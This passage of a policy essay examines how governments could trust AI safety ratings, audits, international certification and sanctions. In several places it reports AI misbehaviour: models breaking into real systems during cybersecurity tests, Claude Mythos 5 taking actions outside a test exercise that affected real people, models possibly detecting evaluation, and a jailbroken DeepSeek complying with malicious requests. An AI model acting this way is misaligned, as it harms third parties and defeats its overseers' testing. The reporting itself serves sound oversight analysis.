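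Here too, the ranking depends on the weights. xAI scored better than Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud on risk assessment and safety frameworks, but got an F for current harms, where both Chinese companies got a C-. A rater who cared mostly about the first two categories would rank xAI above both companies, but the institute weights all categories equally and ranks it below them. Journalists could therefore use the same evidence to criticize the Chinese companies as careless in Washington, or xAI in Beijing.

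Raters also find it harder to collect evidence about companies that don't cooperate. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not send Stanford a report, so the researchers searched for information themselves, with help from a colleague who reads Chinese. They also had an AI agent search independently. For Alibaba, the agent found useful information that the humans had missed on 16 indicators, and the humans found useful information that the agent had missed on 16 others. Some of this information may not have earned points, but a rating based on one search would have been less reliable. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), DeepSeek's final score was 32 and Alibaba's was 26.

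### Audits with inside access

METR, the American evaluation group that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, has had deeper access to the leading companies than any rater. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the AI agents that companies use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. All four are American, so the Chinese government can read an outside assessment of their internal agents, but the US government has nothing similar on Chinese companies.

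Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, describes the dangers the company's models might pose. It sets out its argument as numbered claims, for instance that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. Outsiders can then challenge a particular claim instead of arguing about whether the company is responsible in general.

Writing for METR in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claims about misalignment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one, and less because of the company's safeguards and training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling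 out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

METR agrees that risk is low, but if the models are safe because their abilities are limited, that finding no longer applies once the company trains a more capable one. A foreign government would therefore need a new audit for each major model, preferably before the company started using it.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. The review is more believable because the company allowed such criticism to appear, but readers cannot know whether a company with a veto has blocked other reviews.

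Evaluators have since obtained better terms. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic said it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. OpenAI announced its own arrangement with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

| Arrangement | What the evaluators can see | What the company can do to their report |
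|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic | The internal version of the risk report | Veto or redact it |
| METR's November assessment of Anthropic | Extensive data that is not public | Redact information that is not public, but METR may disclose that it did |
| Six METR staff inside Anthropic | Much of what an employee can see | Require narrow redactions, but not veto it |
| Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI | Whatever falls within an agreed scope for each | Redact confidential information and ask for a delay |

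Redactions can remove the evidence that would convince a sceptical reader. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to the report, METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Some of those developers are Chinese, so this reason applies most strongly to the readers in Beijing who would most want to check the evidence.

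METR published a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so a foreign reader can at least see where the gaps are. It also disagreed with Anthropic in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates research.

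Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR admits that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and says that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank examination, but a bank can't dismiss its examiner, so the comparison makes the arrangement look stronger than it is. However, METR's published criticism is evidence of its independence, and Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic gave up its veto over the embedded team's reports.

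*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) raises another difficulty, which even a perfectly independent auditor would face. An accountant checks a company's books against settled rules, but nobody has settled how to measure whether an AI might try to escape human control. Companies report test results, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on the tests. Cotra therefore wants other researchers to be able to examine the evidence, instead of having to rely on an auditor's private judgement. Financial auditors can keep most of their working papers secret because readers already know roughly how the auditors used them.

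### What the law would add

Illinois has passed the first American state law requiring large frontier AI developers to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). Companies can currently stop admitting auditors when the findings become embarrassing. A legal duty would make that much harder, and other governments could expect a report every year.

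Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals in the US Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how far they go:

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
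- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to others. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow, though most of the measures would take 18 months to start.

None of the three would override stronger state laws, so the Illinois audits could continue alongside them.

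The MONITOR Act would probably be the most informative to Beijing, since refusing to approve a leading American model would be a costly signal. The SAFE AI Act would give evaluators more information, but Chinese officials might see American government staff inside Anthropic as proof that the company works for the state. Regularly publishing the evaluators' findings, including the unfavourable ones, would be the best way to counter that suspicion.

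Companies are also trying to shape these laws. In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the draft would have required no licence for evaluators and let the government block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. He doubted it was better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would have replaced. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state law.

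### When the rated company pays

A law can require an audit but still let the company choose and pay the auditor. Credit rating is the best-known example of the risk in this arrangement. Until the early 1970s, investors paid agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) to grade the safety of bonds, but the agencies then began to charge the companies that issued the bonds.

Moody's switched from charging investors to charging bond issuers before S&P did, which allowed Jiang, Stanford and Xie to measure the effect on ratings in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012). While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P gave the same bonds lower ratings. After S&P switched in 1974, its ratings rose to match those of Moody's, but only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greatest, such as those likely to bring S&P larger fees.

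Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that bundled home loans into securities paid for their ratings and could choose whichever agency offered the best grade. Moody's gave its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007, according to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011). It later downgraded 83% of those it had given that rating in 2006. Fees contributed to the inflated ratings, as did the agencies' models, which badly underestimated the chance that house prices would fall nationwide.

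AI raters mostly avoid this conflict. Stanford is a university, and the Future of Life Institute depends on donations. METR has long said that it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access and computing credits. But dependence on access can create a similar conflict. An evaluator's reputation depends on seeing what others can't, and OpenAI and Anthropic decide who gets access. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report may worry about losing access in the future.

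Employment can also link raters to AI companies. Kevin Klyman, one of the leaders of Stanford's index, began a role at Google in October 2025. The team disclosed this and said that it had settled the scores before he started and that a colleague had reviewed his contributions.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how to reduce the conflict. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year trial in which some factories were assigned an auditor at random. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and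 the factories then cut their pollution.

Illinois or Congress could copy most of this design, with each developer paying into a fund and a regulator assigning the auditor. Random assignment would be difficult at first because few organisations can audit a frontier model. Repeated measurements are easier, as a second team could rerun a sample of the first team's tests on the same model without telling the first team in advance which ones.

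### Do ratings change what companies do?

The Future of Life Institute (2026) says it wants to create "reputational pressure" by making companies' practices easy to compare. Some of that pressure comes through press coverage, such as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), which reported the July grades.

The clearest evidence that ratings affect companies' behavior comes from Stanford's index. Companies' average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024. They disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, and some set up internal procedures for responding to the index.

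The average fell to 41 in 2025, reversing most of the gain. Wan and colleagues had kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged and made several stricter, so part of the fall came from a harder test. But companies also cooperated less. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Some withdrew information they had once published. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power used for its flagship model in 2024 but not in 2025.

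The big companies may be doing just enough to avoid embarrassment. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the 2025 table. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid ranking at the bottom but gain little by ranking at the top. Stanford HAI concludes that transparency depends mostly on how much each company values it, since the industry's incentives neither strongly encourage nor strongly discourage it.

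The 2026 AI Safety Index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic still ranked first because the reviewers also counted its openness and research. xAI had answered the index's earlier surveys but did not respond to the latest one.

Other industries offer somewhat better evidence. In *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (2010), Chatterji and Toffel found that companies with poor environmental ratings later improved more than companies with better ratings or none. Investors used those ratings to choose shares. AI ratings would probably have more effect if insurers or government buyers based decisions on them, but companies would then also have more reason to make themselves look good.

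Audits can change behaviour more directly. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 records, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In August, having to collect records for METR led the company to notice a set that the search had missed, and it found a fourth incident there before METR had examined anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no further case as serious.

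Review can also change what a company claims. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and agreed with its conclusion but found its evidence inadequate. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report and prepared an updated review to cover the changes.

### What would make a foreign government believe a rating

Chinese officials will care a lot about a rater's nationality, especially if the rater is a government. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, published its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*. When testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The figures may well be accurate, but the commerce secretary presented the report as proof that American AI dominates, and a Chinese official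 could reasonably suspect that the department would not have published the opposite result.

A private American rater can earn more trust by criticising American companies. The Future of Life Institute gave xAI a failing grade and ranked it below two Chinese companies, which it probably wouldn't have done if it were simply promoting American AI. A Chinese reader may be more concerned about the institute's politics. In early 2026 the institute launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in the United States. Two of its ten indicators on information sharing also concern its own work: whether a company answered the institute's survey, and whether the company endorsed a 2025 statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. A government can allow for this possible bias by looking at the grades for each area instead of the overall score.

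Chinese and American readers may also disagree about what counts as good conduct. Mowshowitz quotes a list of sacrifices that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company has made for safety. Some, such as its strong safeguards against biological weapons, should reassure anyone. But the list also includes support for export controls and a refusal to sell to Chinese-owned companies, which American readers may see as sacrifices for safety but Chinese readers see as taking sides. A rating meant to build trust between the two countries should leave such items out.

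One remedy is for each country's AI safety institute to run the same test on both countries' models. For example, an American and a Chinese institute could each score the same two models out of 100 for resistance to misuse.

| | American model | Chinese model |
|---|---|---|
| **American institute's score** | 80 | 60 |
| **Chinese institute's score** | 65 | 75 |

Each institute ranks its own country's model first. If both add the same bonus to their own side, readers can work out that the bonus is 15 points and that without it the American model leads 65 to 60. If only one institute is biased, this calculation gives the wrong answer. The two could then compare the models' replies request by request to see where their graders disagreed. A joint test, with staff from both institutes in the same room, would settle such disputes faster but would need more trust to arrange.

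Britain and the United States have come closest to this kind of double checking. In the summer of 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with its cybersecurity safeguards switched off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute disclosed the incident in August, and the institute and Anthropic each published an analysis in October.

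Both analyses found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they compared. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagreed about why newer models had behaved better. The newer models might have been better trained, or might have detected that they were being tested. A single agreed report might have hidden the uncertainty that the two separate analyses exposed. But Britain is an American ally, and Anthropic would be very unlikely to give a Chinese state laboratory a model without safeguards. The American government would probably stop it if it tried.

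The two countries could start with models that anyone can download, which include many of China's best. No company or government would have to grant access, and both institutes could check that they had the same file. This would leave out the most capable American models, which companies keep on their own servers. A laboratory in a country that both sides accept, perhaps Singapore, could test those and publish only the results.

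Models that governments use in secret are even harder to rate. A company may supply its country's armed forces with a version that has different safeguards, and the grade for its public chatbot would not apply to that version. The company itself may know little about how the armed forces use it. The AI Safety Index, which added an indicator on military use in 2026, cites a report about an American strike that is said to have killed around 120 children. Asked about Anthropic's possible role, Amodei acknowledged that he did not know how the military had used the system.

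Domestic auditors with security clearance could test the military versions of AI systems and publish whether those versions passed the same tests as the public ones. A rival country would still have to trust the auditors' report and the government's claim that it had shown them every version.

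## Certifying that a country's rules meet a common standard

When a government inspects its own AI companies, other governments have to trust its account of the result. Jurisdictional certification is a proposed solution in which an international body would check each country's AI rules, and how well the government enforces them, against a common standard. Countries would keep their own laws and regulators, so the scheme would not require a single global regulator.

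Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) set out the proposal in detail in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, where they call the certifying body the International AI Organization (IAIO). It would deal only with civilian AI, meaning all AI except systems a state builds under its direct authority for sensitive purposes such as military or intelligence work.

### From a standard to a ban on imports

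The scheme has five stages:

1. **Setting the standard.** The IAIO and national regulators agree on minimum rules. Trager and colleagues suggest licences for models trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations, for the companies that train them, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A licensed data centre may not serve an unlicensed developer.
2. **Inspection.** Assessors check that a country has put the rules into law and that its regulator can enforce them.
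3. **Certification.** The IAIO certifies the country as a whole. It does not approve any company or model.
4. **Trade.** Certified countries refuse products whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified ones. They may also withhold chips and models from those countries.
5. **Recertification.** The IAIO revises the standard as AI changes, and a country that no longer meets it loses its certificate.

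The threshold of 10²⁴ operations shows why the standard would need revision. A thousand chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach it in 29 days. California's SB 53 now sets its threshold 100 times higher.

International penalties often fail because each government would rather let others punish a rule-breaker. Trager and colleagues suggest certifying only countries that have written the trade ban on uncertified countries into their own law. The ban would then apply automatically, and governments that wanted to spare an uncertified country would have to organise to change the rules. They acknowledge that such an agreement would be harder to launch, and that other members could stop enforcing the ban if one large market left.

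### Why the body would inspect governments

To judge whether a new model from Anthropic or DeepSeek was safe, an international inspector might have to learn how the company built it. The inspector could then pass those secrets to a rival or lose them to hackers. Under Trager and colleagues' proposal, American officials would instead inspect American companies and Chinese officials would inspect Chinese ones. Foreign assessors would examine only how well the officials carried out those inspections. National regulators can also act quickly because they already have legal power over the companies.

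Some secrets could still leak through the standard itself. To set a sensible limit on computing power, the IAIO would have to know how much developers can achieve with a given amount, which depends on their latest training methods. Trager and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which began to use intelligence from member states after the 1991 Gulf War revealed secret nuclear sites in Iraq. The agency shows such material to only a few staff, who sign confidentiality agreements.

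Inspecting governments has a serious weakness, though. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) points out that private companies make many of the most consequential decisions about frontier AI, including what safeguards to use and when to release a model. If a company hides a bad test result from its regulator, the regulator's files will look fine to the assessors. A regulator may also enforce the rules less strictly against a national champion. Assessors could catch some of this by comparing the regulator's files with independent audits like METR's, but they would still learn nothing about military models, which a rival country may fear most.

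### How the Financial Action Task Force reviews countries

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989 to fight money laundering, already reviews countries in much this way. The United States and China are both members, so each lets a group that includes the other review its financial rules.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) takes up to 18 months to review a country, according to its *Mutual Evaluations*. FATF's president appoints a team of experts from other countries, and the reviewed country has no say in the choice. The team spends about four months comparing the country's laws with FATF's 40 recommendations, then visits the country to see whether the laws work in practice. FATF used to concentrate on legal texts but found that "having the laws in the books is not enough". The burden of proof is on the country.

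The country can comment on the draft report and meet the assessors, who then present their findings to FATF's members. The members can overrule a finding only by consensus, and the country under review has no vote. Under FATF's procedures for the current round, members generally have three years to correct the main faults. A government gets credit only for measures already in force, not for draft bills. The next full review comes after six years.

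FATF keeps two public lists of countries with serious faults. Countries on the "grey list" have agreed to correct their faults by a deadline, under closer monitoring. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) listed 22 countries in June. In October FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). The "blacklist" consists of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. FATF asks other countries to take countermeasures against the first two, but only to make extra checks on business with Myanmar.

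### What a place on the grey list costs

When a country is grey-listed, a foreign bank may decide that the extra checks cost more than its customers there are worth, and investors may treat the listing as a general warning, even though grey-listing does not forbid any transaction.

The effect of grey-listing on capital flows is hard to measure because a country with weak financial rules may have other problems that drive investors away. In an IMF working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, Kida and Paetzold (2021) used quarterly data on 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. They started with 2,842 variables that might explain capital flows, built from measures such as American interest rates and countries' credit ratings. They then used a machine-learning method called lasso to select the variables that best predicted either capital inflows or grey-listing,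 and controlled for those when estimating the effect of listing.

One study found that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP after a country was grey-listed, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.6% to 10.5%. When the analysis was limited to the quarters closest to the listing, the fall was 4.8%. Grey-listings made up only 0.7% of the observations, which makes the estimate less precise. Several earlier studies had found little or no effect.

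Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, estimated a smaller fall, of 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. They tried to separate the effect of the formal listing from changes that banks had already made during the review, which may explain part of the difference. For a country with a quarterly GDP of $10 billion, their estimates imply a loss of $130 million to $260 million, compared with $760 million on Kida and Paetzold's main estimate. Even a loss in the lower range would concern a finance minister. Lagarda and Verastegui also found that only 40% to 70% of the loss came back after delisting.

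The threat of listing can push governments to comply before FATF lists a country. Businesses and civil society groups in some countries have used the threat to press their governments, according to a La Trobe University study (2024).

The lists' effect on money laundering is less clear. Trager and colleagues note that 76% of countries complied with FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012, but nobody has a reliable count of laundered money. Lagarda and Verastegui cite research arguing that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance. An AI regulator could likewise learn to satisfy assessors without making any model safer.

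The financial evidence is also of little help in predicting how the United States or China would respond to pressure. Kida and Paetzold excluded China because of its size and other unusual features, and Lagarda and Verastegui found that the losses were concentrated in emerging and developing economies.

### Aviation and shipping

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how governments supervise aviation and publishes the results. It leaves enforcement to national regulators. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) separately assesses whether foreign regulators meet ICAO standards and can restrict a country's airlines if its regulator doesn't. The FAA downgraded Mexico in May 2021, and Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones until the FAA restored the country's rating in September 2023.

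Trager and colleagues report that airliner accidents fell from 41 in 1944, the year ICAO was founded, to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Better aircraft surely explain much of the improvement, so the figures don't show how much the audits contributed.

The International Maritime Organization audits governments in a similar way, and ports can detain or turn away ships from countries that fall short. These checks matter because shipowners can register their ships in countries with lax supervision. An AI company could also move to a lax country, but the proposed import ban would make doing so less attractive.

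Planes and ships have to stop at places where officials can inspect them, but a customer can download a model without any official noticing. Powerful countries also agree more about aviation safety than about AI. Trager and colleagues expect this disagreement to make the IAIO harder to govern than ICAO.

### Accepting each other's tests

Under mutual recognition, two regulators accept each other's tests or licences. This doesn't require an international body, though a common standard helps. Chinese law, for example, recognises a foreign pilot's licence if the requirements for obtaining it meet ICAO's minimum standards. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which runs testing schemes for electrical goods, has its testing bodies review one another and does not let countries repeat the tests. Avoiding repeat tests saves money and makes it harder for a government to delay a foreign product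 for political reasons.

Regulators can take a long time to trust each other this much. The United States and the European Union agreed in 1998 to accept each other's inspections of medicine factories, but the arrangement did not fully cover human medicines until 2019. By then the American regulator had assessed the inspectorate of every EU country. If 20 countries made such agreements in pairs, they would need 190 of them:

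(20 × 19) ÷ 2 = 190

A central body could do the same job with 20 reviews.

One regulator's mistake can also spread to all the others. Before 2019, regulators around the world let the Boeing 737 MAX fly largely because the FAA had approved it, though the FAA had delegated much of the safety work to Boeing. After the plane's second fatal crash, in March 2019, China grounded it two days before the United States did. An agreement on AI tests should likewise let each regulator act first and explain afterwards.

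### A country that does not enforce its law

Suppose a country copies the IAIO's standard into its law word for word, but its new regulator has five employees and approves every application. The country would pass a review of its legal texts but should fail a FATF-style visit, because the assessors would ask for evidence that the regulator had tested models and rejected some.

A perfect approval record would be suspicious if there were many applications. If a competent regulator refuses one application in ten, it has only a 1.5% chance of approving 40 in a row:

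0.9⁴⁰ ≈ 0.015

But few countries have 40 frontier developers. A competent regulator with only five applications would approve all of them 59% of the time. AI assessors therefore couldn't rely on approval rates and would have to read the files and repeat some of the tests, whereas a money-laundering assessor can look for patterns across hundreds of banks.

A good inspection would make the law much more informative to a rival. In the earlier example, Government A gave a 40% chance that Government B was cautious. A licensing law that B might not enforce raised this only to 52%. Suppose that assessors certify 95% of countries that enforce the law but also 20% of those that don't. If cautious governments enforce the law and racing ones do not, a certificate raises A's belief to 84%:

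(0.4 × 0.8 × 0.95) ÷ (0.4 × 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.84

That is as high as it would be if a racing government could not fake enforcement at all. The gain depends on the assessors being hard to fool, and the error rates here are invented.

A bigger problem is that reviews are slow. A FATF review takes up to 18 months, and a country with serious faults normally has another year before it can be listed. An AI company could release several generations of models in those 30 months. ICAO has a quicker procedure that lets auditors declare a "Significant Safety Concern" if they doubt that a government can oversee its airlines. The IAIO could similarly suspend a country's certificate until the country corrected the fault.

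Some governments fail to enforce their laws because their officials lack the skills. After ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States helped train its officials, and the country resolved the concern ICAO had raised. Training would not help if a government wanted its regulator to be weak, so the IAIO would have to find out why enforcement was failing.

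### If the United States or China stays outside

The trade ban would work best against a country that depends on foreign customers. If meeting the standard would cost a country's AI companies $2 billion a year and they earn $10 billion a year from foreign sales, joining pays once certified countries account for more than a fifth of those sales. But if the government thinks that meeting the standard would make it lose a lead over its rival that it values at $20 billion a year, even the threat of losing every foreign customer would not persuade it to join.

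If the United States did not take part, the ban would require certified countries to give up American chatbots and cloud services, and many would probably abandon it instead. They would also have little power to withhold chips, because most of the leading designers are American and US export controls also apply to chips made abroad. They could still require American companies to meet local rules, as the EU does, but that would be ordinary regulation of companies.

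**Without China**, the ban would be easier to start because the United States already restricts chip sales to China. For the same reason, withholding chips would add little pressure. An import ban could hurt Chinese exporters of phones and cars that contain Chinese models, but people could still download the models. Beijing would probably see the scheme as another exclusive club, but its objection would be weaker than its objection to the San Francisco Declaration if the standard were public and China could qualify by meeting it.

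Trager and colleagues accept that a small group of countries may have to go first. Its members would trust one another more and could agree faster, but outsiders would have less reason to regard the standard as legitimate. If both the United States and China stayed out, the group would mostly certify countries that use frontier models without building them. That could still protect consumers, but it would do little to build trust between the two leading AI powers.

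### Who writes the standard and who bears the cost

The founding members could write a standard that their own companies already meet and use it against competitors. Trager and colleagues would give seats on the IAIO's board to countries without frontier companies, and to technical experts and civil society. They also suggest reserving some seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. This would give those countries more influence, but they might not join otherwise.

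FATF's record suggests that fair procedures only partly solve this problem. In 2016 its assessors gave the United States the lowest rating for its rules on identifying the real owners of companies, but the country has never been on the grey list. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but has not blacklisted the country, despite Ukraine's requests.

FATF has since tried to treat countries more evenly. Its criteria for the current round give priority to reviewing its own members, rich countries, and countries with financial sectors larger than $10 billion (FATF, 2024). The least developed countries enter the process only if they pose a significant risk, and they may get two years to improve first. FATF expected the changes to halve the number of low-capacity countries it lists. Its president at the time, Elisa de Anda Madrazo, told AML Intelligence that members that meet the criteria would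 enter the process automatically. Tom Keatinge of the British think tank RUSI still wanted higher standards for the big financial centres, according to *FATF Unveils New 'Gray List' Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries* (2024).

A poor country might not be able to afford an AI regulator. Trager and colleagues propose that the IAIO could inspect companies there at the government's request, while the government kept the power to punish them. This would cost less than training a national team, and foreign buyers might trust the results more. The government would still need courts and officials able to act on what the inspectors found.

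### AI hidden inside goods

In its widest form, the import rule would cover any AI that helped to develop a product. A car might contain no AI from an uncertified country, but an engineer at one of its suppliers might have used such a model to design the brakes. Customs officers could not see this by inspecting the car. If the car has 100 suppliers and each is 99% likely to have used only certified AI, the chance that all of them did is only 37%:

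0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Component declarations could help with models built into a product, but a company could easily leave out a model it used only at the design stage. Trager and colleagues mention the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies each company that handles sustainable timber on its way to the shop, but timber, unlike a model, is a physical thing that a company must buy from someone. A narrower ban, covering only AI services and products that run a model, would be much easier to enforce and still affect the companies that sell frontier models.

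A narrower ban would also be easier to defend under trade law. Besides the security exception that the United States invokes for its chip controls, world trade rules allow restrictions that are necessary to protect life or health. A dispute panel would weigh the importance of the aim, how much the measure contributes to it, how far it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive measure would achieve the same aim. Trager and colleagues think an AI ban based on an international standard would probably pass if it reduced the risks. A ban that customs officers could not apply would not reduce them.

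The closest precedent is a US law of 1989 that restricts shrimp imports from countries that the United States has not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's appeal judges accepted the law's aim but ruled against how the United States had applied it. The United States had in effect required other countries to copy its own programme, and had given some three years to adapt and others four months. It then agreed to accept different programmes that worked equally well, and the judges upheld the revised system in 2001. An AI standard would be safer from legal challenge if countries could also meet it with different rules that achieved the same results.

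### What has happened to the idea since 2023

Governments have not created the IAIO, but researchers have continued to discuss it, including in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a broad research agenda. The agenda also warned that overlapping international forums could make it harder to agree on standards.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues for private bodies because they work across borders more easily than governments do. A private auditor could inspect companies in two countries without waiting for a treaty, but it could not stop imports at a border. If the companies paid it, it would also have the same conflict of interest as a credit-rating agency.

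National rules still differ too much for a common standard to be easy to write. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that almost all of the 20 address the same four functions in similar terms but differ in nearly everything else. Some rely on existing regulators such as financial supervisors, which can act quickly against a bank that misuses a model but have no power over a developer that isn't a financial company. An assessor who only checked whether each function appeared in a country's laws would miss that gap.

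*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) gives more weight to enforcement. It rates governments' regulation of AI agents in tiers, and the top two tiers require regulatory action as well as written rules. It also considers whether countries recognise each other's certificates and have carried out joint investigations since 2024. An IAIO could start from criteria like these, but its assessors would need access to regulators' files to check whether a country meets them.

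## Sanctions against those who undermine the rules

A sanction is a penalty for breaking or undermining a rule, such as a fine, an asset freeze or a trade restriction. AI rules need penalties because a company that risks nothing by hiding an incident has little reason to report it. But a penalty can raise or lower trust between countries, depending on who imposes it and on whom.

### Punishing one's own companies and punishing foreigners

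A government that fines one of its own leading AI companies gives rival governments evidence that it is cautious, because the fine slows its own side. The fine also shows that the regulator can find out what the country's AI companies are doing.

In July 2022 China fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) for breaking data laws, a year after Didi had sold shares in New York despite regulators' worries. The fine shows that Beijing was willing to hurt a successful Chinese company, but it is better evidence of political control than of caution about technology.

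A government gives up much less when it punishes foreigners, and it may even help its own companies. When Washington blacklists a Chinese AI developer or refuses to sell chips, Chinese officials learn little about how cautious Washington is, because they can see only that China has lost something. Even a licensing rule can provoke them. After the US Commerce Department restricted the renting of advanced chips in November 2026, China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). China's commerce ministry said the rule departed from the consensus between the two countries' leaders and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026).

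A rival may judge a case by whom the broken rule restrains rather than by the nationality of the accused. Many of the people American prosecutors accuse of smuggling chips to China live in the United States, and one co-founded an American server company. But the law they allegedly broke exists to keep chips out of China. Announcing an arrest in October, a senior Justice Department official promised to "protect the American advantage in the chips that power this technology" (US Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). Beijing can conclude from such cases that Washington enforces its laws, but not that it limits its own AI. A fine for skipping a safety test would be evidence of such limits, because the broken rule restrains American power.

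States can also impose sanctions together. United Nations Security Council sanctions bind every member state, but the United States and China can each veto them, so neither needs to fear them. The two could still use the council against others, as they did in 2017, when both voted for several rounds of sanctions on North Korea's nuclear and missile programmes. But such cooperation is fragile. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that tracked violations, which left the sanctions in force but without their main source of public evidence.

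### The instruments and what they cost

| Instrument | Legal basis | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|
| EU fine on a developer of general-purpose models | The AI Act; the European Commission has had the power to fine since August 2026 | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| State fine on a frontier developer | California's SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act from January 2027 | Up to $1 million per violation in California; up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for later ones in New York |
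| Prosecution for illegal exports | The US Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Up to 20 years in prison and $1 million per violation |
| Civil penalty for illegal exports | The same Act | About $375,000 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater, and possibly a ban on exporting |
| Entity List | Commerce Department regulations under the same Act | Suppliers need a licence to sell the listed company American technology, and seldom get one |
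| Asset freeze | The US International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 | The target can't use its property in the United States or deal with Americans |
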